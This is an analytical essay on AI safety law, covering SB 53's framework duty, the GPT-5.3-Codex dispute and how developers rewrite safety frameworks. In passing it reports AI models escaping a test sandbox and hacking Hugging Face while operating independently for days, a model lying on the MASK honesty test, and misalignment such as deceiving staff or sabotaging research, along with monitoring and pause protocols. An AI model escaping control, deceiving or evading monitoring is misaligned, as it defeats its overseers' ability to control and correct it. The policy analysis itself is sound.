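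Under British safety law, whether an employer must take a precaution depends partly on its cost. Employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators also express as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a defendant has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

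AI companies could not yet do this calculation reliably. In Anterola and colleagues' paper, the highest plausible figure for annual global cyber harm is ten times the lowest. A safeguard whose cost seems grossly disproportionate to its benefit at the low figure might be worth paying for at the high one.

In the most hazardous British industries, the operator must also write a safety case. This requirement became law for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In it, the operator identifies what could go wrong, explains its precautions and argues, with evidence, that they are enough. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case.

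Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer could argue in an AI safety case that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk resembles a safety case but does not need a regulator's approval. Even with approval, a safety case does not guarantee safety. A British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case's writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

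These regulators had advantages that today's AI regulators lack. They could refuse permission to operate, while none of the three American state laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. They employed engineers who could challenge a company's calculations, and the NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant. They also had engineering codes and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. A record of past jailbreaks is less useful because attackers change their methods and companies replace their models within months.

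Nuclear regulators also had to plan for people who try to defeat safeguards, and their solution would transfer fairly well to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the skills, weapons and possible insider help of an attacker that each plant must be able to repel. About every three years, it tests the plant's defences with a mock assault. An AI regulator could similarly describe an attacker with a given budget, education and amount of time, then hire a team to play the part. This would give "adequate" a testable meaning without prescribing how the company must stop the attack.

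### Listing measures or setting an outcome

A list of required measures has the strengths and weaknesses of any precise rule. Suppose a law requires developers to encrypt model weights, filter biology requests and verify the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions. A judge could order a company to adopt whichever measure was missing, which was impossible with the "reasonable" security program required of LabMD.

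A company could comply with a rule requiring a filter by installing one that attackers already know how to evade. Anthropic warned in 2024 that early detailed rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

An outcome standard, such as a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, adapts better, but companies may wait years for a court to rule on what it requires. In the meantime, some might hold back useful models out of caution, and others might bet that only extreme risks will count as "unreasonable".

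Whether a duty should list required measures or set a test depends on the safeguard. A list suits the protection of model weights, because the measures are well known and change slowly. Preventing misuse suits a test against a described attacker, since the techniques change quickly but a regulator can observe whether the attack succeeds. The test also has to be large enough. Testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed.

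British law also offers a useful way to combine a list of measures with a required outcome. The safety regulator can approve a code of practice that describes how to meet a general duty. If a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court treats the breach of duty as proved unless the employer shows that it met the duty another way. An AI law like this would give companies a predictable way to comply and let them replace an old filter with a better one. An agency could update the code without waiting for the legislature, but the agency would need enough expertise to write a good code, and California's law creates no such agency.

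A code would help least with loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. The median company scored 6% for its measures against this danger, and Stelling and colleagues found mostly research plans. An agency would therefore have no proven measures to list. An outcome standard would still apply, and a developer that could not show its model was controllable might have to keep it off the market.

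## California's duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it. The law doesn't list required safeguards or limit the risk that may remain after a developer applies its safeguards. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to follow its framework, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework meant.

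### What the statute requires

The framework duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that exceed its thresholds for both training compute and revenue. The compute figure includes later fine-tuning and the revenue figure includes affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting up its training or its business. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must produce a short report on each new model but does not need a framework.

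Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing whether safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
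5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

A company must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but the law sets no minimum for either. A company would probably satisfy items 2 and 3 if it set its biological threshold at a model that makes and releases a pandemic virus without human help, and promised that senior staff would then "consider further steps". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers must explain "whether and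 how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy item 5 by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

The statute gives limited support to a stricter reading. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no real protocols may not count as a framework. Courts must also construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but its main stated purpose is transparency. The legislature found that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not impose a duty to take such care.

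No state agency has the job of filling in the detail. In *Hoffman Estates*, officials had written guidelines that made a vague ordinance clearer, but SB 53 does not authorise the Attorney General to write rules about what a framework must contain. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), still counted the required level of detail among the choices California had to make.

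Ziosi and colleagues defend the basic design. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that a law making them disclose their practices will produce evidence for better rules later. The policy writer Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that not prescribing standards may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best ones. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but thinks the companies' record shows that companies shouldn't write their own either.

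### The Attorney General and the $1 million limit

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers, rivals and watchdog groups that spot a breach can only complain to the Attorney General's office. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lowering the penalty and removing the audit requirement were among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

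The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework, which has revenue just above $500 million. The fine is trivial for the leading developers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026), or $1 million about every eight minutes. Delaying a major model by a single day to finish a safeguard could easily cost more than the fine for releasing the model without that safeguard.

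The total penalty also depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute does not define. If a company used a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard, a court might count one violation, or it might count 30 and allow a penalty of up to $30 million. A court would face a similar question if a company skipped four safeguards for the same model.

A court order to install a missing safeguard would often benefit the public more than a fine. SB 53's penalty section does not mention such orders, whereas SB 1047 would have expressly allowed them. The Attorney General may still be able to get one under California's general law against unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

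The law does make violations easier to prove. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, began with an admission in OpenAI's published report on the model. Employees responsible for managing a model's risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

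### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required OpenAI to apply safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had done so before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

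These are the passages of OpenAI's framework that matter most:

| Place in the Preparedness Framework | Wording | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber row, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Midas Project |
| Same row, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass technical controls might compromise OpenAI's oversight of all other risks | OpenAI |
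| Heading of the safeguards column | "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" | OpenAI |
| Separate table, entry for long-range autonomy | Require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Midas Project, though the column heading is "Potential response" |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Showing that a model lacks autonomous capability is one way to meet the standard | Midas Project |

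The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, which does not mention autonomy. OpenAI had already addressed this reading in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards for internal use. It said it meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

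An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. He wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording clear. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, only that it adopt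 a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

### The missing test for autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the case depended on a capability that the company could not measure well. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for passing, and that it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the conclusion.

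Some of the published evidence supports OpenAI. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage attacks. It also failed 3 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, including one that required it to avoid detection.

Other evidence supports the Midas Project, which pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the simulated attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI itself thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber problems after tens of hours of work. These findings don't prove that the model could run a whole attack without direction, but they make it harder to accept a confident claim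 that it couldn't.

The two readings therefore place the burden of proof on different parties. On OpenAI's reading, the state must prove that the model had long-range autonomy, although there is no accepted test for it. On the Midas Project's reading, the safeguards were due anyway, and OpenAI could rely on a lack of autonomy only by establishing it. Under the framework's appendix, the company is expected to do this with "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations", which OpenAI did not have in robust form.

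Even on the Midas Project's reading, the state would have more to prove. OpenAI's staff were using the model, but the framework does not define "large-scale" internal deployment, so a prosecutor would need usage records. The state would also have to show that OpenAI's existing protections fell short of the High standard. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring took place after the fact. OpenAI made the state's task easier by conceding in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

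### Which document bound OpenAI

A breach of the Preparedness Framework violates SB 53 only if that document was OpenAI's framework under the statute. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, but announced it on 28 May 2026, nearly four months after the release (OpenAI, 2026).

In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's statutory framework under SB 53. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.3-Codex under it, Nolan reported that its commitments had become legally binding, and OpenAI's published reply disputed the text's meaning but not its legal force. SB 53 does not require a company to label a document as its statutory framework, so California could argue that the Preparedness Framework was one because it contained protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If OpenAI denied this, it would have to point to another framework it had published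 by 1 January or admit that it had missed the deadline.

OpenAI's one reasonable counterargument would be that it wrote the older document, its Preparedness Framework, for a different purpose. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But raising this difference would also suggest that OpenAI had no published protocols for disasters between the two levels, so its lawyers might prefer not to.

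The disputed clause does not appear in OpenAI's new legal framework. Its absence should not excuse earlier conduct, but it matters for later cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in a second Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing in February, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now".

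The models in July therefore seemed to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition. But by then the promise was in a document that Nolan described as voluntary. A prosecutor would have to rely on the new framework's "appropriate" mitigations and on its tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory". Anthropic had similarly separated its legal and voluntary documents before SB 53 took effect.

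There appears to have been no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No court has ruled on what the clause means or on how to read any framework under SB 53.

### How a court might read the clause

A judge would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the text. The safeguards column begins with "Require" and has no exception for models that lack autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early blog review, described cyber as the only category that triggers the misalignment safeguards.

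OpenAI's best textual argument is that the table should be read across, with each safeguard addressing a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row that involves a model escaping OpenAI's control arises "in conjunction with" autonomy. The heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" supports this reading, as does a later passage in which OpenAI first identifies the plausible routes to harm and then chooses safeguards for each. OpenAI could say that a safeguard against a particular route has no purpose if the model cannot follow that route.

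The appendix weakens that argument because it allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks autonomy. If the standard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model subject to it could use that option. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a text pointless. OpenAI could reply that the appendix is illustrative, but the Midas Project's reading still fits the whole document better.

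If the judge found the text ambiguous, California contract law suggests reading it against OpenAI. When other rules leave a contract uncertain, courts interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty, and they give little weight to a party's unspoken intention. A safety framework is not a contract with the state, but the reason for the rule applies strongly because OpenAI chose every word and could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy". A company would also struggle to claim that it lacked fair notice of a rule it wrote. But judges are often reluctant to penalize a defendant whose reading was reasonable, and applying the rule to frameworks would give companies another reason to promise less.

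OpenAI might instead ask the court to defer to its interpretation of its own framework. Federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) requires that the regulation be genuinely ambiguous and that the reading be reasonable and not an excuse devised after the event. OpenAI published its reading together with the model that the reading excused. It is also a private company defending itself, while an agency is supposed to act for the public.

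A company could try to draft its framework so that courts defer to the company's interpretation of it. Courts often defer to the administrator of an employee benefit plan if the plan gives that administrator discretion to interpret it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already gives the Safety Advisory Group the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That provision does not extend to the meaning of the safeguards, but OpenAI could easily write one that does, and SB 53 has no rule against it.

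### The hospital with an encryption mechanism

A decision about medical records shows how literally a court may read a safety duty when the government seeks a fine. A thief stole an unencrypted laptop from an employee of the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, and two other people there lost unencrypted memory sticks. The devices held data on nearly 35,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital about $4.3 million, partly under a rule requiring it to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt patient data.

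In *M.D. Anderson v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the fine. The hospital had a written encryption policy, gave staff an encryption tool and trained them to use it, which counted as a mechanism. The rule did not specify how well the mechanism had to work or require it to cover every device, so three unencrypted devices did not prove a violation. The court also rejected the fine on other grounds, including that HHS had not penalised other organisations for similar losses.

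OpenAI could likewise argue that its monitoring was a safeguard against misalignment, just as the hospital had a mechanism, and that an imperfect safeguard may be enough. This would be a strong defence for many promises in company frameworks. A company that commits to "implement monitoring" has probably kept its word even if it monitors only a small part of its traffic.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI's actual clause, which calls for safeguards "meeting High standard", because the encryption rule set no standard of performance. Another difference is that HHS wrote the encryption rule, so the court's narrow reading held the government's own loose drafting against it. In a case under SB 53, the company would have written the text, and a narrow reading would reward it for the ambiguity. The decision would not bind a California court, but the state's lawyers should expect OpenAI to cite it.

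### SB 1047's requirement for checkable wording

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, tried to address this problem before a company trained its model. It would have required each safety protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had been followed. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of ensuring that it carried out the protocol "as written". SB 53 has no equivalent of the first requirement.

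Under this clause of SB 1047, OpenAI's admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that its wording was "ambiguous" would have been evidence of a separate violation, rather than a defence as it was under SB 53. The words "as written" would also have made it harder to rely on an intended meaning that did not appear in the safeguards column. Neither the clause nor those words would have settled which reading was correct, so the original dispute could still have reached court.

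If OpenAI had rewritten the clause in advance to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, it would have removed the grammatical ambiguity. The rule would still have failed SB 1047's requirement, because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and a third party could not have readily ascertained whether the condition applied. OpenAI would have had to name a test and a score, or drop the condition and apply the safeguards to every High model. Either change would have resolved the main disagreement before the release. Even if the named test measured autonomy badly, everyone would have known whether the model had passed it.

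SB 1047's requirement is also open to dispute, because experts could disagree about what counts as "sufficient detail". Even precise wording in one part of a rule can move the dispute to another part. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A checkable promise therefore has to specify both the required score and the models it covers.

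Penalties would have been a further difficulty, because SB 1047's fines mostly depended on actual or imminent harm. A badly worded protocol would rarely have led to a fine by itself. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a rewrite, and that order would have been fairly easy to frame. It would have required the company to state whether its safeguards depend on autonomy and, if so, to name the test.

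A legislature could add this requirement to SB 53 without deciding which safeguards are right. It could also set a rule for interpreting frameworks: "If a framework has more than one reasonable meaning, the developer shall follow the more protective one unless it published a clarification before it used or released the model." OpenAI's note would have come too late, since its staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex when the company published the note. Other companies would probably respond by removing any promise that might have a second meaning. SB 53 would let them, because it sets no minimum for what must remain.

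## Companies' power to rewrite their frameworks

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a few words to its framework the day before it released the model. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, for almost any reason, and gives it 30 days to tell the public.

### What the amendment rule requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

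The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A court might borrow a test from securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Dropping a promise to pause would clearly be material, unlike correcting a misspelling.

Clarifications are harder to classify as material or immaterial. In February 2026 OpenAI promised to clarify that its misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI could argue that this would only state what the clause had always meant, while The Midas Project could argue that it would remove a safeguard. The company is the first to decide whether a change is material. If it decides that a change is not, it gives no justification, and outsiders have to compare the two texts to notice the change.

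SB 53 doesn't require companies to mark their changes or keep old versions online. Anthropic does both for recent versions of its scaling policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), its archive of former safety goals, shows each goal's original wording, target date and outcome. Anthropic therefore keeps a fuller record of changes to some of its voluntary goals than California requires for the frameworks it mandates.

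### A loosened safeguard, with dates

Suppose a company's published framework promises a biology filter on any model that can help a novice make a known weapon. In February, testers find that one of the company's models can do this and that its filter is easy to evade. Fixing the filter would take two months.

- **1 March:** The company's leaders adopt a new text that requires only "appropriate monitoring" for these models.
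- **3 March:** The company releases the model with monitoring and no filter. Its website still shows the old promise.
- **31 March:** The company publishes the new text. Its justification is that rivals offer similar models without a filter.

The company probably complied with both the framework duty and the amendment rule. On 3 March it followed the text it had adopted two days earlier, and it published that text on the last day allowed.

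The state could argue that a company must follow the version on its website until it posts a new one, because the law requires it to publish and comply with the same framework. No court has ruled on this argument, and the company could avoid it by publishing the new text on 1 March and releasing the model two days later. The main weakness is therefore that a company can change a promise just before releasing the model that would have broken it, and the 30-day delay adds to the problem.

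The law gives outsiders one early clue. The company must publish its report on the model by 3 March, and an attentive reader might notice that the report does not mention a filter.

If the leaders had adopted the new text on 5 March, the company would have broken its old promise for two days, and the later amendment should not excuse the breach. A prosecutor would need internal records to prove when they adopted it, and SB 53 does not specify what formal step counts as "making" a modification.

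SB 53 forbids a company from breaking its current promises, hiding a material change for more than 30 days, or making such a change without a justification. It does not forbid weakening a safeguard, even to release one particular model. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently just say that a filter cost too much.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

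The best-known rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed this language.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, calls the policy "our voluntary framework". It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

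In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare Anthropic's old and new policies. They report that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of more advanced models, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

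The promise to pause had always been conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

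Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. It also argued that the old policy discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", but adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

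Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but later became more positive. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. If it kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have an incentive to argue that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise that it won't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain its decisions to go ahead with development and release.

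Williams and Freund still worry that a report calling a model's risk unacceptable but justifying its release anyway probably won't cause a scandal, as releasing the model in breach of a promise to pause would have. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat without adding any transparency. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability, either of which a court could easily check.

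The argument for honesty, though strong for a voluntary policy, is weaker for a law that relies on companies' own promises, because the state has less to enforce each time a company makes a more realistic but smaller promise.

Nine months later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still considers halting AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. He describes Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

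The pause is good evidence that a company may hold back models without a standing promise to do so. But California can't enforce the pause through Anthropic's duty to follow its legal framework unless Anthropic writes the pause into that framework. Even then, Anthropic could later remove it.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release of a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a more flexible approach in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions. It would:

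1. rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

A regulator could easily check whether OpenAI had made a public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessments, including one of a rival's safeguards, which it may know little about.

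A competitor clause in a legal framework would also let a company avoid SB 53's amendment rule. A company that invoked the clause would be following its framework, not modifying it, so it would not have to provide a justification. OpenAI's promise of a public acknowledgement partly fills this gap but sets no deadline. OpenAI's newer legal framework has no competitor clause, though its "acceptable" levels of risk are so flexible that the company may not need one.

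In its 2025 rewrite, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that ran against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for a wider social response did not excuse OpenAI from acting.

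OpenAI removed the subject from its own list but has since restored it in its legal framework as "harmful manipulation", because the EU's Code of Practice tells companies to assess that risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for the risk, so it has promised little.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced a larger revision on 18 August 2026, a month after disclosing that some of its models had hacked Hugging Face and shortly after finding that Astra might have reached its top cyber threshold. It said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said it wrote the original well before models approached such capabilities.

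OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI fixed this before it rewrote the document. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in that kind of training or in evaluations. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

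The 30-minute rule is much easier to check than most of OpenAI's promises about safeguards, because an inspector could compare the time of each alert with the time the activity stopped. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post, and it does not appear in the company's legal framework.

On 1 September OpenAI still judged Astra under the Critical threshold in its existing Preparedness Framework, and it had apparently not published a new framework by early December. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it isolates and monitors models from training to release. SB 53 allows a company to do more than its framework requires, but the public has no enforceable assurance that OpenAI will continue the stricter practices.

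### Legal documents and voluntary documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one framework for complying with the law and another for their wider safety policies. A company can therefore rewrite its voluntary framework without changing the one that SB 53 makes binding.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their safety commitments "quietly". The same announcement said that its Frontier Compliance Framework was its document for SB 53 and that its scaling policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the scaling policy's promise to pause and explained why at length. SB 53 probably did not require that explanation, because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

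| Document | Main promises | Can California enforce it as the company's framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Assess cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control using tiers; apply safeguards; protect model weights; respond to incidents | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Keep protections at least as strong as today's on models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons; publish risk reports | Probably not |
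| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Hold back a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels until further measures "sufficiently minimize" it; record why OpenAI accepts the remaining risk | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hold back a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; apply misalignment safeguards before some internal uses | Probably not since May 2026 |

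Companies have good reasons to keep a safety policy separate from their legal compliance framework. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as human extinction or the collapse of global order, while SB 53 covers much smaller disasters. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which its scaling policy no longer includes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to models below the law's compute thresholds.

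The disadvantage is that a company can choose which of its promises the state can enforce. OpenAI's stricter rules on releasing models and on misalignment are in its voluntary document. Moving a promise out of the legal document would be a modification, and probably a material one, which the company would have to publish and justify. A company that never puts the promise there avoids this requirement.

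A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's legal framework and its Preparedness Framework are a single document. OpenAI writes in the legal framework that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. But it identifies the legal framework as "our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law. A court would probably treat the Preparedness Framework as background and enforce at most the parts that the legal framework refers to.

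### How OpenAI changes its legal framework

Under the amendment section of OpenAI's legal framework, the Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the document needs. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It then publishes the changes and its justifications in a changelog within 30 days.

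The changelog OpenAI promises goes slightly beyond SB 53, which requires the new text and a justification but no list of changes. Because the promise is in OpenAI's legal framework, California could sue if OpenAI published a material update without a changelog. The boards' role is weaker, because OpenAI does not promise that either must approve an update or even see it before it takes effect.

OpenAI also commits to keep the document "state-of-the-art" and up to date with its policies and procedures. The state could argue that an amendment removing a standard industry safeguard breaks the "state-of-the-art" commitment. The second commitment helps OpenAI, because it suggests that the company should update the framework to match changes in its practice.

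OpenAI must assess once a year whether the framework is adequate, considering changes in the law, model capabilities and safeguards. A state could easily prove that OpenAI had skipped the assessment, but would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had reached the wrong conclusion.

### Whether binding promises become weaker

A law that makes companies keep their own promises can penalise the ones that promise most. For example, two companies might both monitor their models around the clock, but one promises "continuous monitoring" in its framework and the other promises "appropriate monitoring". If both systems fail for a weekend, the first company has broken the law, while the second, which did the same thing, can argue that its monitoring was appropriate overall. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise the first company to replace "continuous" with "appropriate" in its framework.

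Recent rewrites fit this prediction but do not prove it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But Anthropic blamed competition for its change, and OpenAI adopted its competitor clause five months before California's governor signed SB 53. The law may have affected which document companies put their promises in more than how many promises they make.

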